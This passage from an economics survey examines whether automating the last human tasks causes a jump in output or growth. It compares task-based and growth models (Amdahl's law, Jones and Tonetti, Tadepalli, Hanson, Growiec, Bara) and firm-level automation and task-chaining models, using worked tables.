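In the first row, machines can do as much work as people. Once machines can do half the tasks, each side takes half, and being able to automate more tasks doesn't help because there is no spare machine labour to do them. If the laboratory spread its machines over more than half the tasks, each of those tasks would get less work than the ones people were doing, and moving some people back would increase output. In general, automating the last tenth of the tasks adds nothing unless there is more than nine times as much machine labour as human labour.

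In the bottom row, machine labour is abundant, and human labour limits output until almost every task is automated. Even unlimited machine labour can't raise output above L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), which at σ = 0.5 is 4 when machines can do half the tasks and 100 when they can do nine-tenths. Output at α = 0.9 is already 99, so another million machines would add almost nothing, while automating the last tenth of tasks multiplies output by 101. The gradualists are right about the first row and roughly right about the second, but the third row supports those who expect a jump.

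Freedom to move makes the jump much smaller. With machines 100 times as productive as people, automating the last tenth of the work multiplied speed by 10.9 under Amdahl's law, but here it multiplies output by 1.8. Most of the rise also comes before the last task. In the bottom row, raising the automated share from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies output by 51, and automating the final 1 per cent only doubles it.

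The size of the jump therefore depends on whether the range of tasks machines can do keeps pace with the amount of machine labour. Suppose machine labour grows from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000, while the automated share rises from 0.5 to 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Output goes from 2 to 11, 101 and 1,001, growing about as fast as machine labour throughout, with no extra jump at full automation. Now suppose the automated share stays at 0.9 while machine labour keeps growing. Output goes from 2 to 11, 55 and 93, and then jumps to 1,001 when machines can also do the last tenth of tasks.

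Tadepalli designed the formula to find out when AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, and warns that the model is unsuited to full automation, since it always leaves some tasks for people. The column for α = 1 applies the formula beyond that limit. The formula also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and accounting for it would probably lower the largest numbers in the table. It also assumes that every researcher can do any remaining task equally well, which overstates how flexible people are.

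### How much depends on σ

When σ is lower, doing more of one task compensates less for a shortage of another. Output is therefore lower before full automation and jumps more when the last task is automated.

| σ | Ceiling at α = 0.9 | Ceiling at α = 0.99 | Effect of the last tenth if X = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | × 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 720 | × 373 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 | × 101 |
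| 0.61 | 366 | 134,000 | × 32 |

At σ = 0 the ceiling is 1/(1−α), as in Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 for the whole economy, and Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61 for AI research. The weak links that Jones and Tonetti expect to slow growth would therefore also make the jump larger when the last tasks are automated, provided machine labour was already abundant by then.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimated how much coding tools had raised the total output of researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and the estimate also sets a lower bound on σ. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent a share β of half their time on coding, that AI made them g times as fast at it, and that it gave no help with anything else. If they divide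 their time sensibly, their total research output rises by a factor of

[β · g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, with β in place of p. However fast coding became, researchers would still have to do the other half of the work, so they could use at most twice as much code. They would have no reason to write more, which rules out an eightfold rise. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise would require AI to make coding 114 times as fast, and researchers would then spend only 3.5 per cent of their time on it. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

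The bound is weaker than it looks, because AI may write longer code. Kwa's rough central guess is that AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same purpose, so the true rise in code would be about 4.4-fold. A σ of 0.3 would then require coding to be only about 20 times as fast, with researchers still spending 11 per cent of their time on it, which is much easier to believe. The most rigid version of the bottleneck, σ = 0, still doesn't fit, because under it researchers could not have more than doubled their code.

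Kwa's estimate of the overall gain hardly depends on σ. Taking the eightfold figure at face value, research output rises by a factor of 2.75 at σ = 0.5, 2.83 at σ = 1 and 2.91 at σ = 2. But the size of any further gain depends heavily on σ. If AI went on to speed up the other half of the work as much as it had sped up coding, output would rise by a further factor of 8.5 at σ = 0.5, 2.8 at σ = 1 or 1.7 at σ = 2. A single measurement of a half-automated laboratory is therefore not enough to predict whether the final jump would be large or small.

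### Switching when the costs are equal

Tadepalli's formula makes the strong assumption that machines are useless at a task until they can do it, and from then on are as efficient at it as at every other automated task. Jones and Tonetti assume instead that machines could do any task at some cost, and that this cost changes continuously.

A firm uses people for a task as long as they are cheaper than machines. Suppose a clerk checks invoices for $2 each and a machine could do it for $5, but the machine's cost falls by a fifth every year, to $4, $3.20, $2.56 and then $2.05. Soon after the fourth year, the machine's cost reaches $2 and the firm switches. The firm saves nothing at first, because the clerk and the machine cost the same, but a year later it pays $1.60 per invoice. Its cost was flat before the switch and falls by a fifth a year afterward, so the switch changes the rate of progress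 without causing a jump.

Jones and Tonetti prove that this holds across a whole economy. If each task switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity growth. Growth comes from machines and people getting better at the tasks they already do, and the benefit of automating a task comes from the machine's later improvements. They compare this to measuring how much new companies contribute to growth. Apple's contribution was tiny in its first year but very large if one includes everything it did afterwards.

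The result changes if the machine's cost does not fall smoothly. If the machine had been unable to read invoices until an update let it check them for 2 cents each, the firm's cost would have dropped by 99 per cent at once. Formulas in which a task goes from impossible to fully efficient in one step build this kind of drop into every task, including the last.

A bottleneck makes the drop less likely, because it makes people's work so valuable that firms have a reason to use even very poor machines. In the case above with 10,000 units of machine labour and α at 0.9, one more researcher would add about 1.2 million times as much output as one more unit of machine labour. The laboratory would therefore gain from using machines for the last tenth of the tasks even if they were a million times less efficient there than elsewhere. The next table allows for such machines, again with σ = 0.5 and one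 unit of human labour.

| Machines' efficiency at the last tenth of tasks, compared with the rest | Output |
| --- | --- |
| Zero | 99 |
| 1/100,000 | 104 |
| 1/10,000 | 168 |
| 1/1,000 | 667 |
| 1/100 | 2,798 |
| 1/10 | 6,767 |
| Equal | 10,001 |

Output still rises 101-fold, but no tenfold improvement in the machines raises it much more than fourfold. If their efficiency at the last tasks doubled every year, they would take about 13 years to go from one ten-thousandth of human efficiency to parity. If a single new model made the whole improvement, output would rise about sixtyfold as soon as the laboratory deployed it.

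Much of the disagreement over the last human tasks is about whether machines pass through the middle rows of that table, as Christiano expects, or skip them, as in Yudkowsky's examples. Both kinds of task exist. A machine that drafts mediocre research plans can still be useful if it drafts a thousand and somebody picks the best. But a machine that lands an aeroplane safely nine times out of ten is no use to an airline at any price, so steady improvement in its skill could look from outside like a sudden change from impossible to possible.

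### From complements to substitutes

Growiec's model of a task with two sub-tasks also shows who receives the output. A simple numerical version has one worker and σ = 0.5 between the sub-tasks. Matching the worker's output takes one unit of machine labour in the first sub-task and 100 units in the second. Under partial automation, machines can't do the second sub-task at all. "Labour's share" is the part of the output paid to the worker.

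| Machine labour | Output, partial automation | Labour's share | Output, full automation | Labour's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91% | 1.8 | 91% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 99% | 3.3 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 99.9% | 18 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | nearly 100% | 167 | 1% |

While there is less than one unit of machine labour, the worker divides her time between both sub-tasks. More machine labour lets her spend less time on the first, so it substitutes for hers and her share falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Between 1 and 10 units, she works only on the second sub-task and the machines only on the first, so their labour complements hers. Each additional machine makes her work relatively scarcer, and her share rises to 91 per cent.

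Up to 10 units, it makes no difference whether machines could do the second sub-task, because they are worth more in the first. Above 10 units, output approaches a limit of 2 if machines can't do the second sub-task, and nearly all of it goes to the worker because her work is the only thing in short supply. If machines can do it, some of them move into the second sub-task and people and machines become substitutes again. Output then grows with the number of machines, while the worker's share falls towards zero.

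Under full automation, her pay stays at about 1.65 however many machines there are, while under partial automation it rises slowly towards 2. It stays exactly constant under full automation only if people and machines are perfect substitutes within each sub-task. Growiec shows that if they are slightly imperfect substitutes, wages keep rising under full automation, but more slowly than output. If people can also choose how long to work, they work more as partial automation advances and less as full automation does. In the simplest case they eventually stop working, because wages are so small compared with the income from machines.

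Output in the full-automation column bends upwards as machines enter the second sub-task, but doesn't jump. It would jump only if machines became able to do that sub-task late, when machine labour was already plentiful. If that happened at 10,000 units of machine labour, output would rise from 2 to 167. The worker's share of output would fall from nearly all of it to 1 per cent, so the worker's pay would fall by about a sixth just when output rose most.

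As a real example, Growiec contrasts Kodak, which employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, with Instagram, a start-up with a tiny staff that Facebook agreed to buy in 2012 for about a billion dollars. Kodak's workforce grew for decades while it automated parts of photography, whereas Instagram could deliver a picture to a viewer with no human work. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because Kodak made film and cameras, while Instagram's users bought their phones from companies that employed many factory workers.

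## Growth models: does acceleration wait for full automation?

Growth models add feedback over time to the production formulas. Part of each year's output goes into new machines and research, research lets machines do more tasks, and the next year's output is larger as a result. In some of these models, growth accelerates long before machines can do every task, while in others it barely changes until they can do nearly all of them.

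### Machines that first help workers and then replace them

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson models an economy with two uses for computers. Ordinary computers complement people, which raises the value of human work, while intelligent machines can take over people's jobs. Both halve in price every two years. While intelligent machines are too expensive to be profitable, nobody builds them, and wages rise with output. Once they are cheap enough, investors build as many as they can profitably employ, and the machine workforce grows far faster than a human population could. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, though people can still get richer if they own a steady share of the machines.

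Hanson assumes that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and other technology improves by 1 per cent a year. Under these assumptions, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before intelligent machines arrive and 45 per cent a year afterwards, so its doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months.

The growth rate jumps because machines become competitive at every human job at the same moment. Hanson also considers an economy in which humans keep some jobs permanently, perhaps because customers like being served by a person. If these jobs keep a fifth of human labour's original weight in production, output doubles every 27 months. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

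| Share of human labour that machines can replace | Growth a year | Time for output to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 20% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 50% | 17.5% | 4 years |
| 80% | 31% | 27 months |
| 100% | 45% | 18 months |

In Hanson's model, growth quadruples by the time machines can replace half of human labour, and the last fifth of human work matters no more than any other fifth. This is because Hanson sets σ = 1, which lets cheap machine work make up for scarce human work without limit.

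In another version of Hanson's model, technology improves with experience of production. Machines then need to take over only about 4 per cent of human labour's weight before steady growth becomes impossible and the economy accelerates without end. Hanson bases the paper's conclusions on the version in which technological progress comes from outside the model, which he considers more conservative. To show that such speeds are not absurd, he cites an extrapolation of very long-run growth, but it predicted that the economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025, which now looks too early.

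### Steady growth with almost no human tasks left

If σ were 1, automation should have raised both growth and machine owners' share of income throughout the twentieth century. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* notes that both were fairly stable, and explains this with a σ below 1. As machines take over more tasks, their owners' share tends to rise, but the tasks that machines already do become cheap and buyers spend a smaller part of their income on them, which can cancel out the rise.

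Growth settles at a steady rate if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks a year eventually makes output grow by about 2 per cent a year, whether people still do a tenth of all tasks or a thousandth. In the chapter's example, growth stays steady as automation approaches 100 per cent, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income. Nearly complete automation therefore need not bring any acceleration. The growth rate depends on how fast the human share shrinks, and would be about ten times as high if machines took over 10 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

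Full automation is different because machines can then make more machines without human labour. Suppose an economy invests 20 per cent of its output, loses 5 per cent of its machines to wear each year, and needs 2.5 units of machinery for each unit of yearly output. Its stock of machines grows by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. If the machines needed no workers and became twice as productive, the same investment rate would make the economy grow by 11 per cent a year. At four times the productivity, it would grow by 27 per cent. Every improvement in the machines permanently raises the growth rate, so continued improvement makes growth explosive.

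The economists Trammell and Korinek, who review such models, conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. In the framework of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. If either still depends on people, the need for human labor can hold back the whole process.

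### What automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti test this account on American data and then use the results to simulate the future. The March 2026 version of their paper, which they mark as preliminary, covers the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. They use official statistics on each sector's output, labour, capital and factor incomes to calculate productivity growth, which is the growth in output that additional workers and machines do not explain. It averaged 1.2 per cent a year in private business.

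No statistical office records which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used a chatbot, OpenAI's Deep Research, to estimate this. It listed essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals. Jones and Tonetti then averaged the answers. For private business, the estimated automated share was 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Each year, on average, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

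The calculation also depends on which tasks are automated first. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are easy to automate, while many that people do without effort, such as walking, are hard to automate.

They then split productivity growth into a baseline and a contribution from machines. The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and all other improvements. The machines' contribution is their share of income multiplied by the gap between the rates at which machines and people improve. For private business, the baseline is at most −0.1 per cent a year and the gap is at least 3.6 percentage points. With a machine share of 35 per cent, the contribution is roughly 1.3 points, which accounts for all of the growth.

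To see how much of this depended on automating new tasks, Jones and Tonetti rerun their model with no new tasks automated after 1950. Machines still improve as fast as they actually did, but their output becomes so cheap that their share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, instead of reaching 42 per cent. Productivity growth is at least 87 per cent lower. The table gives the minimum loss for three values of σ, of which Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3.

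| Sector | List frozen in | Loss if σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private business | 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Computers | 1987 | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Software | 1987 | 25% | 50% | 95% |

A loss above 100 per cent means that productivity would have fallen. The losses since 1987 are smaller partly because they had less time to build up. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), notes on a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". By another definition its share is zero, because a firm that switches to a machine when the costs are equal gains nothing at that moment.

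The chatbot's answers affect the result more than any of these choices. If the true rate of automation was half of what it reported, the gap between machines and people in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no frozen-list figure for that case, but with so small a gap, the method could not establish more than a negligible loss. They plan to repeat the queries many times to estimate the error, which would reveal random variation in the answers but would not correct a consistent bias.

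The general claim that tasks are complements has better support. Computing power has become vastly more abundant, but the share of private business income going to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent. If abundant computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would presumably spend a growing share of their income on it.

### Two simulated futures

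For the future, Jones and Tonetti assume that a fixed share of output pays for research, so research spending grows with the economy. Research produces ideas that improve machines, which makes it worthwhile for firms to automate more tasks. New ideas also become harder to find. In their calibration, each time the stock of ideas doubles, research spending must rise eightfold to keep that stock growing at the same rate.

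They run the model with two speeds of machine improvement. The first continues the pattern of the whole private business sector since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and in 2060 people are just 13 per cent richer than they would have been without acceleration. The second lets all machines improve relative to people as fast as machines in the computer industry have. Growth then starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

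Each run has three variants: machines can eventually do every task, 3 per cent of tasks stay human permanently, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Under the whole-economy pattern, the three output paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so observers in 2075 could not tell from output whether full automation lay ahead.

Jones and Tonetti write that growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, but their own variants suggest a slightly weaker conclusion. In the computer-industry run, growth explodes even in the variant where machines are always useless at one last task. It fails to explode only when a block of tasks stays human permanently. Elsewhere, Jones puts the condition more loosely, writing that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority" of the weak links.

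The model's behaviour depends on Φ, the percentage by which output eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 per cent. If Φ is above 1, the feedback sustains itself. Jones and Tonetti calculate 0.95 for the whole-economy pattern and 2.06 for the computer industry. Their shortcut for deriving Φ from the rate of automation gives 0.98 at 1.7 per cent a year and 1.02 at 1.8 per cent, so a tiny error in the chatbot's estimate could move the cautious scenario across the threshold. Even then, the scenario would take a very long time to look different, because growth accelerates slowly when Φ is close to 1.

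Even in the explosive run, growth does not jump suddenly. If growth follows the curve that passes through its 2030 and 2040 values, the first one-year doubling of output begins about three years before the explosion. Output quadruples in the four years before that doubling begins, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

The dates are not very reliable, because the fast run starts with growth at twice its actual rate and the numbers have already changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) reports that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows for.

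### A boom that ends

People may always do some tasks themselves. Jones and Tonetti suggest, as examples, calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. If so, growth in their model eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which they assume to be 0.5 per cent a year. But output can rise a long way first, because the limit set by human work rises as people move to the remaining tasks.

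The size of the rise follows from their formula. The table starts from their 2023 figures, with 81 per cent of tasks automated and 42 per cent of income going to capital, and assumes σ = 0.3 and no improvement in people's own productivity.

| Tasks that stay human for good | Rise in output per person before it levels off | How long that would sustain 30% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3-fold | 4 years |
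| 5% | 8-fold | 8 years |
| 3% | 18-fold | 11 years |
| 1% | 85-fold | 17 years |

If people must always do some of the tasks, growth therefore cannot accelerate forever, but it could still accelerate dramatically for a time. With 5 per cent of tasks left to people, output could double three times. The formula limits the size of the boom but does not determine its speed, which depends on how quickly engineers extend what machines can do and how quickly firms build those machines.

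If machines later took over the remaining work, output could jump again, because machines that had sat partly idle for years for lack of human labor could then be fully used. The model may exaggerate this second jump because it assumes that firms keep investing a fifth of output in machines even when extra machines earn almost nothing. Real firms would build fewer machines, so they would have less idle capacity to bring into use.

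### An explosion without a last task

Tadepalli asks whether AI research could accelerate before machines can do all of it. The paper concerns a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with fixed numbers of computer chips and human researchers. Better AI affects research through greater capability (here, the share of research tasks that AI can do) and greater efficiency (how much work each chip does on those tasks).

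In the model, the share of tasks that only people can do falls as technology advances but stays above zero at every level of technology. Human work still limits research, but the limit keeps rising. With σ = 0.5, it quadruples each time the human share halves. An explosion needs the limit to rise faster than new ideas become harder to find. If A is the level of technology, the model's assumptions are

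human share = A^(−μ), work per chip ∝ A^η, growth rate of A ∝ R^λ · A^(−β)

R is research output. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. In the long run, R grows in step with either the amount of machine work or the limit set by people, whichever rises more slowly. Progress therefore accelerates for good only if both of these hold:

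λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, machines finish their own tasks quickly, and the tasks that still need people hold up progress. When only capability improves fast enough, the same amount of machine labour is spread more thinly over more tasks. Efficiency gains act like growth in the number of automated researchers, and a fixed number of researchers cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find.

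Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return, which is the number of times the relevant quantity doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The return has to exceed 1, because each advance must make possible more research effort than the next one requires. The efficiency figure comes mainly from the falling cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance. The capability figure combines the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete with an estimate of how much research work consists of long tasks.

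| | Capability | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline return | 3.45 | 1.07 |
| Median of simulations | 2.01 | 1.07 |
| 95% interval | 0.60 to 8.22 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Simulations with a return above 1 | 85% | 56% |

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the choice of ranges and on a model that leaves out important things.

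On these numbers, the tasks left to people are not the main obstacle. Even if σ were 0, the baseline capability return would be about 1.35. It falls below 1 only with less favourable data, such as the lowest estimate of how quickly long tasks thin out, which would give about 0.8 at σ = 0.3. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Published estimates of that rate differ more than tenfold.

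The capability estimate rests on the strong assumption that a task is hard for AI because it takes a person a long time. On this assumption, each doubling of the length of task AI can manage automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. A short decision that needs excellent judgement would count as easy. The model also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any person. Such AI could cause an explosion, while a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent one.

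Tadepalli's model conflicts with Jones and Tonetti's less than it seems to, because in both models human work vanishes as growth explodes. When Tadepalli's two conditions hold, technology becomes infinite at a definite date, and the human share has shrunk to nothing by then. "Never fully automated" means that people still do something at every finite level of technology, not that they are still working decades later. Tadepalli adds that the acceleration can already be under way and self-sustaining while people still do some of the work.

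*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the infinities come from a convenient choice of equation, in which the speed of progress is a power of the current level, so they need not be taken literally. With slightly different equations, growth outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite. According to the paper, some limit will probably stop the real process before the point at which the equations reach infinity.

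### From AI research to the whole economy

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use a growth model to identify two feedback loops that can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Better technology in each research sector speeds up progress in the others, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough.

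In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, machines do all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Full automation matters to this result only in software research. Bottlenecks do not change the conclusion as long as machines take over further tasks fast enough, so here too the speed of automation matters more than whether it is complete at the outset.

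The same line of work began with Davidson's 2023 estimate of the time from 20 per cent to full automation of cognitive tasks. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, and the later models do not simply update it. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start where the earlier interval ended, with AI that can do all AI research. They give a 60 per cent chance that an explosion from that point would compress more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one year.

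Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* separates three feedback loops, again assuming automated research. It gives about a 50 per cent chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, 65 per cent for better chip designs and technology, and 80 per cent for the production of more chips. These figures are judgements. The loops with better odds also involve more of the physical economy. Software can improve within days, but building a chip factory takes much longer unless machines can do most of the work.

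### When physical work stays human

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers an economy in which AI can do all mental work but physical work needs vastly more computing power. The paper modifies a model by Pascual Restrepo in which growing computing power eventually automates every essential task and labour's share of income falls to zero. In Bara's version, people keep the physical tasks permanently if computing power stops growing before it can automate those tasks, or if no amount of computing power could automate them.

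A numerical example assumes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work, and that total computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Labour receives half of all income between those two points and none afterwards.

Growth accelerates before the 92nd year. Bara gives physical and mental work equal weight and sets σ = 1, so output grows at about half the rate of computing power, or roughly 10 per cent a year, while people still do all the physical work. Automating that work then doubles the growth rate to about 20 per cent. If σ were below 1, the amount of physical work people could do would limit output, even with unlimited mental work.

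The 92-year wait depends even more on how fast computing power grows. If it doubled every year, machines would take over physical work after 27 years. The example also assumes that the computing needed for physical work stays constant, so better robot software would shorten the wait further. Slow growth in computing power delays the automation of physical work, but only growth that stops too soon would prevent it permanently.

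### Why the models disagree

Different values of σ explain part of the disagreement, but the models differ far more in how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks.

| Model | σ | What people still do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson | 1 | A fifth of human labour's original role, or nothing | Growth of 31% or 45% a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy | 0.3 | A share of tasks that at first shrinks by 1.7% a year | Growth of 2.5% in 2075 |
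| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 0.3 | A share of tasks that at first shrinks by about 4% a year | Explosion shortly before 2060 |
| Tadepalli | 0.61 | A share of AI research that shrinks by about 69% a year | Explosion in 49% of simulations |
| Bara | 1 | All physical work for 92 years | Growth of about 10% a year in the meantime |

At Jones and Tonetti's rate for the whole economy, the limit that human work sets on output rises by about 2.4 per cent a year. In Tadepalli's baseline, the corresponding limit on AI research rises about twentyfold a year. If the two values of σ were swapped, the first limit would rise by 4.4 per cent a year and the second fivefold, so most of the difference would remain.

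Both speeds could be right, because they describe different kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti's average covers seven decades of farms, shops and factories, where a new machine has to be built, delivered and paid for. Tadepalli's covers a few years of work done on computers, where a new model can take over a task everywhere as soon as its developer releases it. If both speeds continued, AI research could accelerate sharply while output elsewhere grew at close to its usual rate. Growth in the rest of the economy would accelerate only once the improved AI began to automate tasks there much faster than any earlier technology did.

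## How firms remove the last human steps

Growth models represent automation as a rate, such as 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks a year, but inside a firm it is a series of decisions about what to automate, how well the machine has to work and who checks it. Recent economic models differ on whether these decisions remove people gradually or in blocks. Two older cases, the New York Stock Exchange and the telephone company AT&T, show what happened when firms took people out of a process.

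### When the last bit of accuracy costs too much

A firm might automate most of a task and leave the rest to people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a model in which the firm chooses how accurate its AI system should be. Accuracy takes data, computing power and larger models, all with diminishing returns, so going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times as much as getting to good. The wages saved rise only in proportion to the uncertainty the system removes. The firm therefore improves the system until a little more accuracy would cost more than it saves.

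Li and colleagues measure the work left to humans with entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to settle something. Suppose an inspector sorts parts into eight equally common types, which takes three questions. If a camera system narrows each part down to two types, one question remains, and the inspector's time falls by two-thirds. This assumes that the time people take is proportional to the uncertainty they have to resolve, which experiments on reaction times support. Automation is full when the system alone makes no more mistakes than a typical worker.

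The researchers trained an image-recognition model in 80 different settings to measure the resources that accuracy requires. In a task with two possible answers, a small system could replace 80 per cent of the human work. A system with about a hundred times as much training computation and four times as much data could replace 91 per cent. With 500 possible answers, the same increase in computation and data raised the share from 35 to 75 per cent.

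How much of a task a firm automates also depends on how many users share the cost of the system. Suppose a system that does nine-tenths of a task costs $50,000 a year and one that does all of it costs $500,000, regardless of how much either is used.

| Yearly wages for the task | Total cost with people only | With the cheaper system | With the better system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $54,000 | $500,000 |
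| $200,000 | $200,000 | $70,000 | $500,000 |
| $20 million | $20 million | $2.05 million | $0.5 million |

The small firm in the first row keeps its workers, and the larger firm in the second row automates partially. If a hundred firms of the larger size shared one system, they would automate fully.

The estimates for the United States follow the same pattern. They cover 420 visual work tasks and use error rates from a survey of 3,778 people who knew the jobs. If every firm had to build its own systems, it would pay to automate 10.8 per cent of this work, measured by wages, with 8.4 per cent partially automated and 2.4 per cent fully automated. If one system for each task served the whole economy, it would pay to automate 99.6 per cent, including 95.8 per cent through full automation.

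Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only for firms that build systems for themselves. They treat the economy-wide case as an upper bound, but AI companies already sell the same model to millions of customers, so much of the work may end up closer to that bound than to the single-firm case. The outcome also depends on how complex the work is. If the firms in each industry shared systems, airport security screeners would lose nearly all their visual work to full automation, because it involves at most 15 categories. Zoologists, who must distinguish more than 250 kinds of animal, would keep part of theirs.

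When systems are shared across an industry, the average partial system does 93.4 per cent of the visual work. If people do the other 6.6 per cent at their old pace, Amdahl's law limits the whole job to about 15 times its original speed, however fast the machine is. The model leaves out the value of speed because it counts only the wages firms save on a fixed amount of work. A customer who pays extra for an answer within a second could make the last 6.6 per cent worth automating even when the wage savings alone would not. The estimates therefore probably understate the case for full automation where speed is valuable.

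### One check for a whole run of steps

That model treats each task separately. In most processes, the output of one step goes into the next, and whenever work passes from a machine back to a person, that person has to check it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can lead a firm to automate several adjacent steps at once.

In their model, a person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also let AI do a run of adjacent steps with a single check at the end, which they call a chain. If AI fails at any step in the chain, it has to repeat the whole run. The expected human time for a chain is

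t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check the final result once, and each q is the chance that AI gets one of the steps right. Their example has three steps.

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm decides on each step separately, it uses AI only for step 3, and the total human time is 35.4 units. If AI does all three steps in a chain, it needs 3.9 attempts on average, but a person spends only 4 units checking each attempt, so the total is 15.6 units. The firm gives step 2 to AI even though a person is better at it, because having a person do it would break the chain, and somebody would again have to do or check step 1.

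The order of the steps therefore matters as well as their content. Demirer and colleagues describe a process with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, human time is lowest without any AI, at 28 units. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, having AI do both lowers human time to 24.2 units.

Steady improvement in AI can then cause sudden reorganisation. In another of their examples, a person needs 6 units of time for a hard step and 8 for an easy one, and checking the easy step takes 4. AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard step with probability α¹¹.

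| Quality of AI (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Human time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | People do both steps | 14 |
| 0.7 | AI does the easy step and a person checks it | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | AI does the easy step and a person checks it | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both steps, with one check at the end | 7.4 |
| 1 | AI does both steps, with one check at the end | 4 |

The firm forms the chain when α reaches about 0.92. A person then stops doing the hard step altogether, but total human time doesn't jump, because both arrangements require the same amount of human time at that point. However, a small improvement in AI now saves about 29 times as much human time as it did just before. The same pattern occurs when firms switch from a clerk to a machine at the point where the costs are equal. If the firm waited until α was 0.95 to reorganise, human time would drop from 10.2 to 7.4 all at once.

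People never leave this process completely, because somebody checks the end of every chain, and that check takes 4 units of time even when AI is perfect. Chaining therefore explains how people disappear from the middle of a process but explains little about the final check.

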